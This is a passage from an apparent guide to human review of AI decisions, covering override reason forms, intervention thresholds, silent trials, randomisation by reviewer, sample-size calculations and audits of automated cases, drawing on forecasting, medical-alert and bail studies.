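| The same for both | 50 | 25 | 33% | 87.5% |
| Higher for harmful overrides | 20 | 25 | 24% | 84.5% |

When reviewers must record a reason for each override, they outperform the AI only if they are more confident in their helpful overrides than in their harmful ones. If they are equally confident in both, the requirement cuts both evenly, and accuracy can't rise above 90%. If they are more confident in the harmful ones, they drop more of the helpful ones, and accuracy falls.

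Reducing helpful and harmful overrides by the same proportion lowers accuracy when overrides help on balance. In the earlier example, a reviewer raised an AI's accuracy from 80% to 84% with 80 helpful overrides and 40 harmful ones. If having to record a reason on a form halved both numbers, accuracy would be only 82%.

It isn't obvious which row describes a given team. Sales forecasters seem to have made their largest adjustments when they had solid information, which suggests that their confidence was well founded. The fact-checkers who went against a confident AI were overconfident. Before introducing the requirement, an organisation can find out which row applies by having reviewers rate their confidence in each override for a few weeks, then comparing the ratings for helpful and harmful overrides.

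The form's effect also depends on the importance of the case. If the reviewer thinks an error would be ten times as serious, the same form raises the confidence they need from 50% to only 52%. A modest amount of effort should therefore mostly remove overrides that the reviewer considers unimportant, and some jobs have many of these. Goodwin and colleagues cite a pharmaceutical company whose managers spent about 80 person-hours a month in meetings to agree adjustments to forecasts. Adjusting improved only 51.3% of the forecasts, and half of the improvements raised accuracy by less than 0.37%, so losing many of those adjustments would hardly matter.

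### Forecasters who had to give a reason

Goodwin (2000) tested a reason requirement in a forecasting experiment. People received statistical forecasts of series that followed a regular pattern except when foreseeable special events disturbed it. Earlier research had found that people in this position change reliable forecasts unnecessarily and ignore forecasts that would be an ideal starting point for an adjustment. Goodwin tried three ways of improving this:

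- The statistical forecast stood unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it.
- The forecaster had to record a reason for changing it.
- The forecaster entered an adjustment (such as "+40") instead of a new forecast (such as "140").

Making the statistical forecast the default and requiring a reason for overriding it each led people to use the forecasts better and improved accuracy. Asking for an adjustment was less successful, perhaps because it changes how people enter a correction without requiring them to have a good reason for it.

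In their later paper, which also tested a ban on small adjustments, Goodwin and colleagues report that requiring a reason significantly reduced unnecessary adjustments without making people less likely to make beneficial ones. But just having to answer "Do you wish to make an adjustment?" also reduced unnecessary adjustments, so part of the benefit may come from the interruption rather than the reason. A team that has no use for the recorded reasons could try the question first.

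These forecasters could tell fairly clearly when an adjustment made sense, because a special event was either coming or not. A forecaster with no event to cite would have struggled to fill in the form. Many reviewers of AI outputs have no such clear signal that an override is warranted.

Experiments that make people justify overriding an AI are hard to find. The 2025 study by Beck and colleagues comes close, but participants had to type the correct figure instead of a reason. The extra task reduced harmful overrides but left more errors uncorrected. Typing a figure takes effort but doesn't require an explanation, so the study is better evidence of the risk of adding effort than of the risk of requiring reasons.

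Beck and colleagues also point out that their ten-item task may have been too short to show the full effect, since the extra work could feel more burdensome as a session goes on. They suggest having one group judge whether outputs are right and a second group correct the outputs the first group flags. That would work for corrections but not for reasons, because only the person who overrides the AI knows why they did it. Beck and colleagues also suggest future research on loan officers who must document a rejection of the AI's recommendation.

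### Extra steps in hospitals

More evidence comes from medicine, mostly from studies of clinicians overriding alerts. These alerts often come from fixed rules, such as "these two drugs interact", and many don't matter for the patient in question. The studies are therefore better evidence of how busy professionals react to extra steps than of how often they are wrong to override an AI.

In a trial described by Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Brian Strom's team tested a "nearly hard stop", an alert that doctors could usually override only by phoning the pharmacy. The alert appeared when doctors tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase warfarin's bleeding risk. Doctors dropped the order after 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in a control group under standard practice.

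The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately had received it late. None of them came to harm. The hard-stop group had 194 alerts, and doctors dropped 111 orders, about 85 more than they would have at the control group's rate. The trial didn't measure how many bleeds this prevented, so it can't show whether the step did more good than harm, even though only four delays are known.

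Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, required doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert about ordering warfarin together with an NSAID, a type of painkiller that includes ibuprofen. A control group saw an ordinary warning that needed no response. Doctors dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a reason and 28% of the ordinary ones, so the requirement had no detectable benefit.

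The contrast between the two trials fits the model, although they involved different drugs and doctors may have had better grounds for combining warfarin with a painkiller. A reason that takes seconds to enter barely changes what a doctor does, while a phone call takes time and brings in a pharmacist who may object. A password falls somewhere in between. At Hokkaido University Hospital, doctors had to enter one to override an alert about a dangerous drug combination. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) found in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that they did so for 111 of 170 alerts. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how many more alerts they would have overridden without the password.

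A written reason can have more effect when other people will see it. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested an intervention called accountable justification. When clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that didn't call for one, the software asked them for a written justification, which went into the patient's record. If they left the box empty, the record stated that they had given none. Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic didn't need to write anything.

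Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so the justification accounts for only about 7 of the 18 percentage points. An organisation that only compared prescribing before and after introducing such a form would have attributed the whole drop to it.

The smaller pilot for this trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, is an example of that problem. The prescribing rate for the same kind of infection fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. It fell both with and without the justification prompt, and none of the interventions had a significant effect on it. All the clinicians had completed a training module first.

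The main trial's effect also faded after the prompt was removed. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the year after clinicians stopped having to justify it, while in control clinics it fell from 14% to 12%. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 8 percentage points to about 2. Among clinicians who had instead received comparisons with their peers, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. Having to justify a prescription seems to have restrained clinicians more than it taught them, so an organisation should expect to keep the requirement in place.

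Meeker and colleagues counted prescriptions for conditions that antibiotics don't help, so their trial is good evidence that a visible reason reduces bad decisions, but much weaker evidence about how it affects good ones. An organisation that reviews AI outputs has both good and bad overrides and can't tell them apart in advance.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in almost all of them. It also mentions the nearly hard stop, and a hospital where following an alert may have been a mistake, because infections after heart surgery rose once the alert encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics.

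### Whether the recorded reasons are true

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared the reasons doctors gave for overriding drug-interaction alerts with patients' records. They reviewed 496 overrides by 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode especially often, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. Even in this group, a step that deterred overrides indiscriminately would have prevented about two appropriate overrides for every inappropriate one.

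The recorded reasons were less reliable. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician said they would monitor the patient as recommended, but the records showed that they did so in only 43 (36%). In 78 of the 496 overrides, clinicians reported that the patient had already taken the two drugs together, but Slight and colleagues found no evidence of this in the records.

Some of the missing monitoring may have been done but not recorded, and some patients may have taken the drugs before joining the practice. Even so, a manager who counted reasons without checking any would have judged what happened next far too favorably. A good override can also have a poorly written reason, so the writing is not a reliable guide to whether the decision was sound.

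### The pull of the recommendation

Requiring a recorded reason makes overriding harder, so an organisation should first consider how much pressure reviewers already feel to follow the AI. For example, a judge who releases someone against an algorithm's advice may be blamed if that person commits a crime, but if the algorithm recommended release, the judge can point to the recommendation.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a change in Kentucky law to measure this effect. Judges there set bail in brief phone calls with court staff, who could tell them whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same, so judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation. They could override it by saying a few words.

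Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 30%, compared with high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Albright's explanation is that a mistake harms judges less when it agrees with an official recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, and this could account for part of the change. But Albright estimates that judges had already consulted the levels in about 81% of cases. Among minor cases with no risk factors, where judges should have learned little from the level, the increase was still 14 points. Protection from blame is therefore a convincing explanation, though the data can't directly show what judges were worried about.

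Judges often overrode the recommendations even though following them offered some protection from blame. If judges had always followed them, more than 90% of defendants would have avoided money bail, but only 46% of white defendants and 36.7% of Black defendants did after the recommendations were introduced. Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. A log of reasons would at least have given the courts something to examine when investigating that difference.

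McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn the same idea into a model. Suppose that detaining someone who would have behaved well costs 1, and releasing someone who goes on to misbehave costs 4. A judge who minimises the expected cost releases anyone whose risk of misbehaving is at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and a judge who goes against it and turns out to be wrong suffers a further personal cost of 5. The judge then releases only people whose risk is at most:

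1 / (1 + 4 + 5) = 10%

For a defendant with a 15% risk, release is the better decision, with an expected cost of 0.6 against 0.85 for detention. But adding the personal cost raises the judge's own expected cost of release to 1.35, so the judge follows the algorithm and detains the defendant, leaving unused any information the judge had that the algorithm lacked.

Reviewers risk blame only for overrides that turn out to be wrong, but they have to write a reason for every override. Even a reviewer who is certain of being right, and so doesn't fear blame, has to fill in the form. A reviewer who is only fairly sure also has to consider the blame, and requiring a reason can increase it by recording who disagreed with the AI.

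McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the person would otherwise weigh the evidence perfectly, so any added burden on deviating from the AI makes decisions worse. People who override too much don't weigh the evidence perfectly, and some added burden may bring them closer to the right decision, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be. If reviewers already fear blame for going against the AI, even a short form may lead them to accept its recommendations too often.

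One remedy in the model is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its confidence is lowest. Reviewers then have nothing to deviate from and can use their own information freely. In practice, an organisation could require reasons only for overriding high-confidence outputs. For the low-confidence cases that an intervention threshold sends to people, it could show no recommendation, or show one that reviewers can reject without giving a reason.

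### A form for recording reasons

The evidence supports using a form that takes well under a minute to complete and asks mainly for information the AI didn't have. Reviewers choose one reason code and write one line. The software fills in the rest: the AI's output, confidence and version, the replacement, the reviewer and the time.

| Reason code | Example of the one-line note | What the organisation can do with it |
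|---|---|---|
| The AI lacked a fact | "Supermarket promotion in the week of 12 May" | Give the AI that information in future |
| The AI had a wrong input | "Screen shows no earlier referrals, file has three" | Repair the record or the data feed |
| The AI misjudged facts it had | "Counted a refund as income" | Test whether the error recurs |
| A rule or policy requires another result | "Customer qualifies for the hardship scheme" | Check what the AI is meant to aim for |
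| Other | Free text | Create a new code if a reason is common |

A list of the information the AI used should appear next to the form. Otherwise reviewers can't know whether the AI was missing a fact, and they may report one it had already taken into account. Knowing which factors the algorithm considered also made people more accurate in the demand-forecasting experiments described earlier.

The list should also appear before the reviewer decides, because people may resent a challenge to a decision they have already made. If reviewers have already seen the question "Do you know something the AI doesn't?", the form gives them a place to write their answer and feels less like a demand for an excuse.

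**Emergencies.** When a delay could hurt somebody, as with the nearly hard stop, the override should take effect at once and the reviewer should give the reason later, for example by the end of the shift. The organisation should track how often people use this route, because frequent use in routine cases suggests the ordinary form is too slow.

If only overrides need a reason, accepting is always easier. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, a 2026 essay on AI in personnel decisions, argues that a system requiring a long justification to disagree but only a single click to agree is in effect designed for acceptance. Requiring a reason in every case would remove the imbalance but waste a lot of time.

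A compromise is to require a reason for every override and, in a random one in 20 cases, for an acceptance too. Reviewers should know which cases these are before deciding them, so that overriding in those cases takes no more writing than accepting. In 1,000 cases with 150 overrides, this adds about 43 reasons for acceptances to the 150 for overrides. At 30 seconds each, the reasons would take a little over an hour and a half to write.

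The random cases also show how much the form discourages overrides. If reviewers override 15% of the cases in which both choices need a reason, but only 9% of the others, the extra writing is probably deterring them. It takes several thousand cases to distinguish such a difference from chance. Even with the random cases, overriding takes more work than accepting overall, because 19 out of 20 acceptances still take one click.

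### Using the reasons

The codes become valuable once the organisation knows which overrides were right. Suppose it checks the 150 overrides from the 1,000-case example and finds this:

| Reason | Overrides | Helpful | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI lacked a fact | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| The AI had a wrong input | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| The AI misjudged facts it had | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Other, including policy | 15 | 2 | 13% |

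Reviewers are good at spotting missing or wrong information but bad at second-guessing the AI's judgement. If they stopped making overrides based only on a different reading of the same facts, 42 helpful and 28 harmful overrides would remain, and accuracy would rise from 85% to 91.4%. The organisation could tell reviewers this, or require a colleague's agreement for overrides recorded under that reason code. Banning these overrides would be unwise because they include the eight cases in which the AI misjudged the facts.

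Some recorded reasons are worth investigating before anyone checks the outcomes. If several reviewers report the same wrong input within a week, a data feed may be broken. In Allegheny County, recording why hotline workers departed from the child-welfare tool's scores might have exposed the tool's faulty data sooner.

Training the AI directly on overrides is risky, even when the stated reasons sound good. In this example, two thirds of the overrides are harmful, so the AI would learn more mistakes than corrections. It is safer to use the reasons to decide what to investigate, and to train only on cases with a confirmed answer.

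### Boilerplate and reasons written by AI

People who fill in the same form many times a day find the quickest way through it. They pick the first reason code on the list, paste the same sentence or write "clinical judgement". Requiring a minimum length makes the boilerplate longer but doesn't improve the reasons. Shuffling the codes can show whether people are choosing whichever is first, but it also slows down those who use the form honestly.

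Checking the recorded reasons works better. Each month, someone can compare a small random sample with the underlying records, as Slight and colleagues did, to see whether the missing fact existed and whether the AI lacked it. Reviewers also have more incentive to write something useful if they see results, such as a note that the forecasts now use the promotion calendar because of their reports.

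Once managers treat some codes as better than others, reviewers will learn to use the favoured ones. If "the AI lacked a fact" never leads to questions and "the AI misjudged facts it had" always does, reviewers will start choosing the first code for overrides that belong under the second, while overriding the same decisions as before. Precision for the favoured code will then fall, which is a useful warning sign.

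Reviewers can now have a language model draft the reason, which removes most of the effort and nearly all of the reconsideration that writing it would prompt. The draft may also include a plausible justification the reviewer never considered, so the log no longer shows why they overrode the AI. An organisation can let software transcribe speech, correct spelling or suggest a code after the reviewer has written the note, but the note should be in the reviewer's own words, even if clumsy. A fragment such as "promo wk 20, not in data" is more useful than a polished paragraph that could apply to any case.

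### Legal exposure and the UK guidance

A written reason can protect a reviewer who had good grounds, but it can also become evidence against them or their employer. Reviewers who know this may write defensively or stop overriding. They have some reason to worry. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* describes four experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which 1,801 people judged who was responsible for AI-assisted lending decisions. Participants held a human decision-maker more responsible when that person worked with an AI rather than another human, by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale.

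The essay also notes that California's rules require employers to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years. A hasty remark about a job applicant could therefore resurface long after the reviewer has forgotten the case. Another reason to keep the record to one factual line is that free text can contain health details or other personal information that the organisation has to protect.

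Keeping no record of reasons is also risky, because the organisation then can't show that anyone considered the case. If managers investigate both the AI errors that reviewers accepted and the errors that reviewers introduced equally seriously, following the AI gives reviewers less protection from blame. It also helps to tell reviewers in writing that the organisation uses their reasons mainly to improve the system, as long as that is true and nobody promises that the log will stay private in a lawsuit.

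The *Human review* guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log when a human reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. It also calls for suitably qualified reviewers with manageable caseloads, and for organisations to report their accuracy and bias test results to senior management. Caseload also affects the log, because a reviewer without time to examine a case can't record a true reason for overriding the decision.

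A log of overrides doesn't record what reviewers did when they agreed with the AI. In its work on automated recruitment, the ICO reports that participants at a roundtable considered it a key challenge to ensure and demonstrate that human involvement was not tokenistic. An employer with 50 well-argued overrides and 5,000 unexplained approvals would struggle to demonstrate this. Reasons for a random sample of the approvals, checked against the files, would be much better evidence.

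## Testing the remedies and checking them in use

Much of the evidence for thresholds, accuracy displays and requirements to record reasons comes from students, online workers or doctors dealing with simple alerts. An organisation's reviewers may respond differently, so it needs to test a remedy on them before adopting it. Results may also improve for reasons other than the remedy, as they did in the antibiotic trial's control group, so a before-and-after comparison isn't enough.

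### Running the change silently first

In a silent run, the new system works in the background and reviewers can't see its outputs. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hospital can use a silent run to check an AI's accuracy on the hospital's own patients and estimate how many alerts the AI would produce. A hospital can't learn from a silent run whether patients would do better, because nobody acts on the outputs.

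Thresholds are well suited to a silent run, in which reviewers still see every case while the software records which ones it would have kept from them. The organisation then checks the overrides on those cases. If 80 were harmful and 16 were helpful, the threshold would have prevented the 80 but also lost the 16. Because reviewers see every case during the silent run, the organisation still has to find out how they behave when they get a shorter queue of harder cases.

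The software can calculate the figures for an accuracy display every week to check whether they are stable enough to show. A reason requirement can't really be tested silently, since it works only through its effect on the reviewer. But a colleague can try the planned reason codes on 50 past overrides and count how many fall under "other".

An NHS evaluation of AI triage for chest X-rays, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, began with a silent trial, in which staff reviewed the AI's outputs afterwards and used them to choose its settings and prepare a safety case. *The silent trial*, a paper on a kidney-scan AI, advises checking that a clinic sees enough patients to finish such a trial in a reasonable time. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), no formal guidelines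 exist for silent trials, and some of the trials its researchers reviewed reported measures that weren't clinically useful. It is therefore sensible to write down beforehand which results would stop the launch.

### Randomising by reviewer

When testing an accuracy display, it is better to randomise by reviewer than by case, so that half the reviewers see the display on all their cases and the other half carry on as before. If the display appears on only a random half of cases, a reviewer who sees the AI's record on one claim will remember it on the next, even if the display is hidden. The software should also assign cases at random, so that both groups get the same mix.

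*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised by case, so one judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently may ignore the score. In one of the paper's models, judges follow a score only if they have seen it in more than a certain share of their cases. If that share is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of cases would make it look useless, even though judges would follow it if they always saw it.

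Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, calculate how large such errors can be. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions. People who always see its advice gradually come to agree with it 20 percentage points more often than they did at first, whether it is right or wrong. If they see it on only half their cases, their agreement rises by 10 points. Extra agreement helps in 90% of cases and hurts in 10%, so each point adds 0.8 points of accuracy. A trial that shows the advice on half the cases would therefore miss 10 points of agreement and underestimate the long-run benefit by 8 points of accuracy.

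Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over time.

Randomising by reviewer can also fail if reviewers influence each other, for example by discussing the display with teammates. The organisation may then have to assign each whole team or site to one version, which usually means the test needs more people.

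### Measuring decision quality

The main outcome should be the quality of the final decisions, measured as the share that are right or, if some errors are worse than others, the average harm from errors. The measure has to include every case, even those that a threshold kept from reviewers. Otherwise the threshold group will look worse just because its reviewers saw only hard cases.

The people who judge the decisions shouldn't know which group made them. Because only overrides change the AI's results, the organisation can save work by checking every override but only a sample of the accepted outputs. It should mix the two sets of cases so that the judges can't assume a case was overridden.

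The results should give helpful and harmful overrides separately, because harmful ones can become rarer for two quite different reasons. Reviewers may have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or they may simply want more evidence before they override anything. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers override and F the share of right ones. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 11% becomes −1.23. Then:

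sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

Sensitivity measures how well reviewers tell right from wrong. The criterion measures how much evidence they require before overriding.

| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 50% | 11% | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Reviewers judge better | 50% | 7% | 1.48 | 0.74 |
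| Reviewers are only more cautious | about 40% | 7% | 1.23 | 0.86 |

In 1,000 cases with 900 correct outputs, the last two rows each have 36 fewer harmful overrides than the first. But the more cautious reviewers also make about 10 fewer helpful overrides. Their caution reduces total harm if all errors are equally serious, but increases it if a missed error is nine times as serious as a harmful override.

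Measuring accuracy alone can miss a shift in how much evidence people need before making a judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 members of the public look at sets of 16 words and decide whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI help, three got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and a fifth could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the three that got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The group that explored the evidence needed about as much as the group without AI.

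Knowing more about such puzzles made people more sensitive but didn't protect them from the shift. The experiment had only 20 puzzles per person, and the criterion concerned spotting themes rather than an AI's errors. Still, if accepting a false theme had been much worse than missing a real one, the recommendations would have done harm that didn't show up in the accuracy figures.

### How many reviewers a trial needs

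Suppose reviewers now override 11% of the AI's correct outputs, and the organisation hopes a remedy will reduce this to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs this many correct outputs:

n = 7.85 × [0.11 × 0.89 + 0.07 × 0.93] / (0.11 − 0.07)² ≈ 800

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the formula gives about 890 cases per group. But the formula treats every decision as independent, and decisions by the same person aren't. A reviewer who distrusts the AI will override it repeatedly, so the organisation learns less from 100 of that person's decisions than from one decision by each of 100 people.

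Multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC allows for this, where m is the number of correct outputs each reviewer sees. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between reviewers. An ICC of 0.05 would mean that reviewers' rates typically differ from the 11% average by about 7 percentage points. With that ICC and 100 correct outputs per reviewer, the multiplier is 5.95, so each group needs 4,760 correct outputs, or 48 reviewers.

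| Correct outputs per reviewer | Reviewers per group, ICC 0.01 | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 71 | 109 |
| 100 | 16 | 48 | 88 |
| 400 | 10 | 42 | 82 |

Running the trial for longer soon stops helping. At an ICC of 0.05, each group needs at least 40 reviewers however many cases they handle. It is more useful to record each reviewer's override rate before the trial and adjust for it. If the rates before and during the trial have a correlation of 0.7, this cuts the 48 reviewers to about 25. (When the table gives a small number, such as 10, it is wise to add a few more, because the formula is less reliable for small groups.)

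These figures cover only harmful overrides. If nothing else changes, the fall from 11% to 7% raises overall accuracy by 3.6 points, from about 85% to 89%. Detecting that increase takes about 1,400 cases per group before allowing for repeated cases, roughly 55% more than the 890. An organisation that treats decision quality as the main outcome should plan for the larger number.

Showing that helpful overrides have not fallen is harder still. With 48 reviewers per group, about 530 of the AI's outputs in each group would be wrong. If reviewers override half of them, the trial can measure a change in that share only to within about 7 percentage points either way. In the earlier payment example, missing a fraud cost nine times as much as blocking an honest payment. At that ratio, a 4-point fall in helpful overrides would cancel the whole benefit, and this trial could easily fail to detect a fall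 that small.

The organisation should fix the length of the trial in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes it more likely that a chance result will be mistaken for a real effect. The trial should stop early only for serious harm. Somebody outside the project team should check for that during the trial, as the review board did when it stopped the trial of alerts that doctors could override only by phone.

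### Testing the remedies alone and together

Three remedies, each either on or off, can be combined in eight ways. A factorial trial randomly assigns each reviewer to one of these combinations. If 96 reviewers are split evenly, 12 get each combination, but 48 have the accuracy display and 48 don't, and the same is true of the other two remedies. One trial can therefore estimate the average effect of each remedy with as many reviewers as it would take to test just one.

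Averages can mislead, though, because the remedies act on the same overrides. Suppose the AI gets 898 of 1,000 cases right. Reviewers who see every case make 100 harmful overrides and 50 helpful ones. If a threshold sends them only the 150 cases where the AI is least certain, they make 20 harmful overrides and 34 helpful ones. Displaying the AI's overall accuracy would then halve both kinds of override, with or without the threshold.

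| | Harmful overrides | Helpful overrides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 100 | 50 | 84.8% |
| Display only | 50 | 25 | 87.3% |
| Threshold only | 20 | 34 | 91.2% |
| Both | 10 | 17 | 90.5% |

On its own, the display raises accuracy by 2.5 points. With the threshold in place, it lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, because most of the remaining overrides are helpful. An organisation that relied on the average of the two effects, a gain of 0.9 points, would add the display and make its final system worse.

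The display is also misleading on these cases. The AI is about 90% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on the 150 cases that reach a reviewer. If a reviewer is right on 70% of those cases and makes errors independently of the AI, the AI is right in 39% of their disagreements. A reviewer who relied on the 90% figure would expect it to be right in 79%. A display used with a threshold should therefore show the AI's accuracy on cases below that threshold.

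A requirement to record reasons may also work differently once an intervention threshold is in place. An override of an obvious mistake takes a few words to explain, but on a hard case the reviewer may have to describe how several doubtful facts fit together. Recording a reason is then most work in the cases where overrides are most likely to be right. But reviewers with fewer cases also have more time for each. It isn't clear which effect matters more, so this has to be tested.

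Some remedies work well together. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested combining their explanations for low trust with those for high trust. Using both gave higher accuracy than using either alone, for science questions and for doctors' diagnoses, and neither weakened the other. The combination also worked when a real language model replaced the simulated AI. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy on science questions was 67.8% with the explanations and 58.4% without them. But the two kinds of explanation never appeared at the same time. A threshold, a display and a form all affect the same decision, so they could more easily interfere with each other.

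Detecting an interaction between remedies takes about four times as many reviewers as detecting an effect of the same size from one remedy. Few organisations have 400 reviewers, so most would do better to add remedies one at a time, beginning with the threshold because it determines which cases the other remedies apply to. They can then test the accuracy display among reviewers who already work with the threshold, and later add the form for recording reasons and test that.

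### Auditing the cases that no reviewer sees

Once a threshold is in use, confident errors go through without anyone looking at them. An audit can estimate how many there are:

1. Draw a random sample from all the cases that went through automatically.
2. Have someone judge each case from the original material, without the AI's answer.
3. Compare the two answers, and have another person settle any disagreement.
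4. Calculate an upper limit for the error rate.

Hiding the AI's answer matters because people shift their judgments towards it, as the radiologists did even when the AI was unsure. The third step is necessary because the auditor may be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the AI was right in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed.

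If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, this is about 5%. An audit that finds no errors in 300 cases therefore gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 1% on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit, so it is about 3% for 100 cases without errors and 0.1% for 3,000.

| Errors found in 300 cases | Best estimate | Upper 95% limit |
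|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

A 1% limit on the error rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because it allows for up to 1,000 errors among 100,000 automatic cases. Auditors also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of the AI's errors, a clean audit of 300 cases supports a limit of 1.25%.

An organisation can audit more cases of a rare or new type, as long as it weights the results. Suppose 10% of automatic cases are of a new type, and auditors check 150 of those and 150 of the rest. They find three errors in the new type (2%) and one in the rest (0.7%). The overall error rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.7%, or about 0.8%. Dividing four errors by 300 cases would give 1.3%, which is too high.

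Repeated audits can also reveal when an AI is getting worse. Suppose an AI's usual error rate is 1% and the organisation audits 300 cases every quarter, about five each working day. If the organisation investigates whenever it finds seven or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If the error rate rises to 3%, it has roughly an 80% chance of noticing within one quarter.

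### When the AI gets worse

Relying on reviewers to notice that an AI is failing would be risky. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians in Germany, 18 of whom were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The instructions said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

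The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the physicians classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, but this didn't help them spot errors. On the last ten sounds they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness or harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline in their final answers. Their first answers were also right more often than their final ones. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had been told to expect 96% accuracy.

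In one session, the physicians made the mistakes of both rejecting the AI's suggestions too often and accepting them too often. At the start, they would have done better to accept every suggestion. By the end, when all of the AI's answers were wrong, they were accepting about 42% of them.

Real failures are usually less abrupt, and physicians normally have a patient in front of them. In the last ten trials, the researchers also mismatched the sound and its picture on screen, so the AI's errors may not fully explain that result. But the mismatch was meant to be an extra clue that something was wrong, and most participants still didn't notice.

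In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) responds to the trial by recommending planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues do for AI agents. An organisation needs both planted errors, which test the reviewers, and the random audit, which tests the AI. It also needs a way to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

Reviewers can also lose trust in an AI that hasn't changed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, describes cases in which trust fell sharply after visible errors even though the AI was performing as well as expected. Overrides will then rise while the audit results stay the same.

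An AI may look less accurate when people successfully act on its predictions. If a hospital's AI flags patients who are about to deteriorate and nurses treat them in time, many of its predictions will seem wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore warn against treating every change in measured performance as a decline in the model.

### When the effect of a remedy changes

A remedy that works in its first month may not work in its sixth. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that can separate the possible reasons. Some reviewers have the remedy throughout and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. In month four, for example, the results might be:

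| Reviewers | Accuracy in month four |
|---|---|
| Never had the remedy | 85% |
| Received it for the first time this month | 90% |
| Have had it since the start | 87% |
| Had it since the start and lost it this month | 82% |

The remedy immediately produces a gain of 5 points (90 − 85). Habituation, the effect of getting used to the remedy, then reduces this gain by 3 points (87 − 90), leaving an overall gain of 2. Reviewers who lose the remedy do 3 points worse than people who never had it (82 − 85), which suggests that they have lost some skill.

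If a remedy's early benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest further training, or offering help only where it is most useful. If a remedy does harm at first but improves later, reviewers should practise with it before using it on real cases.

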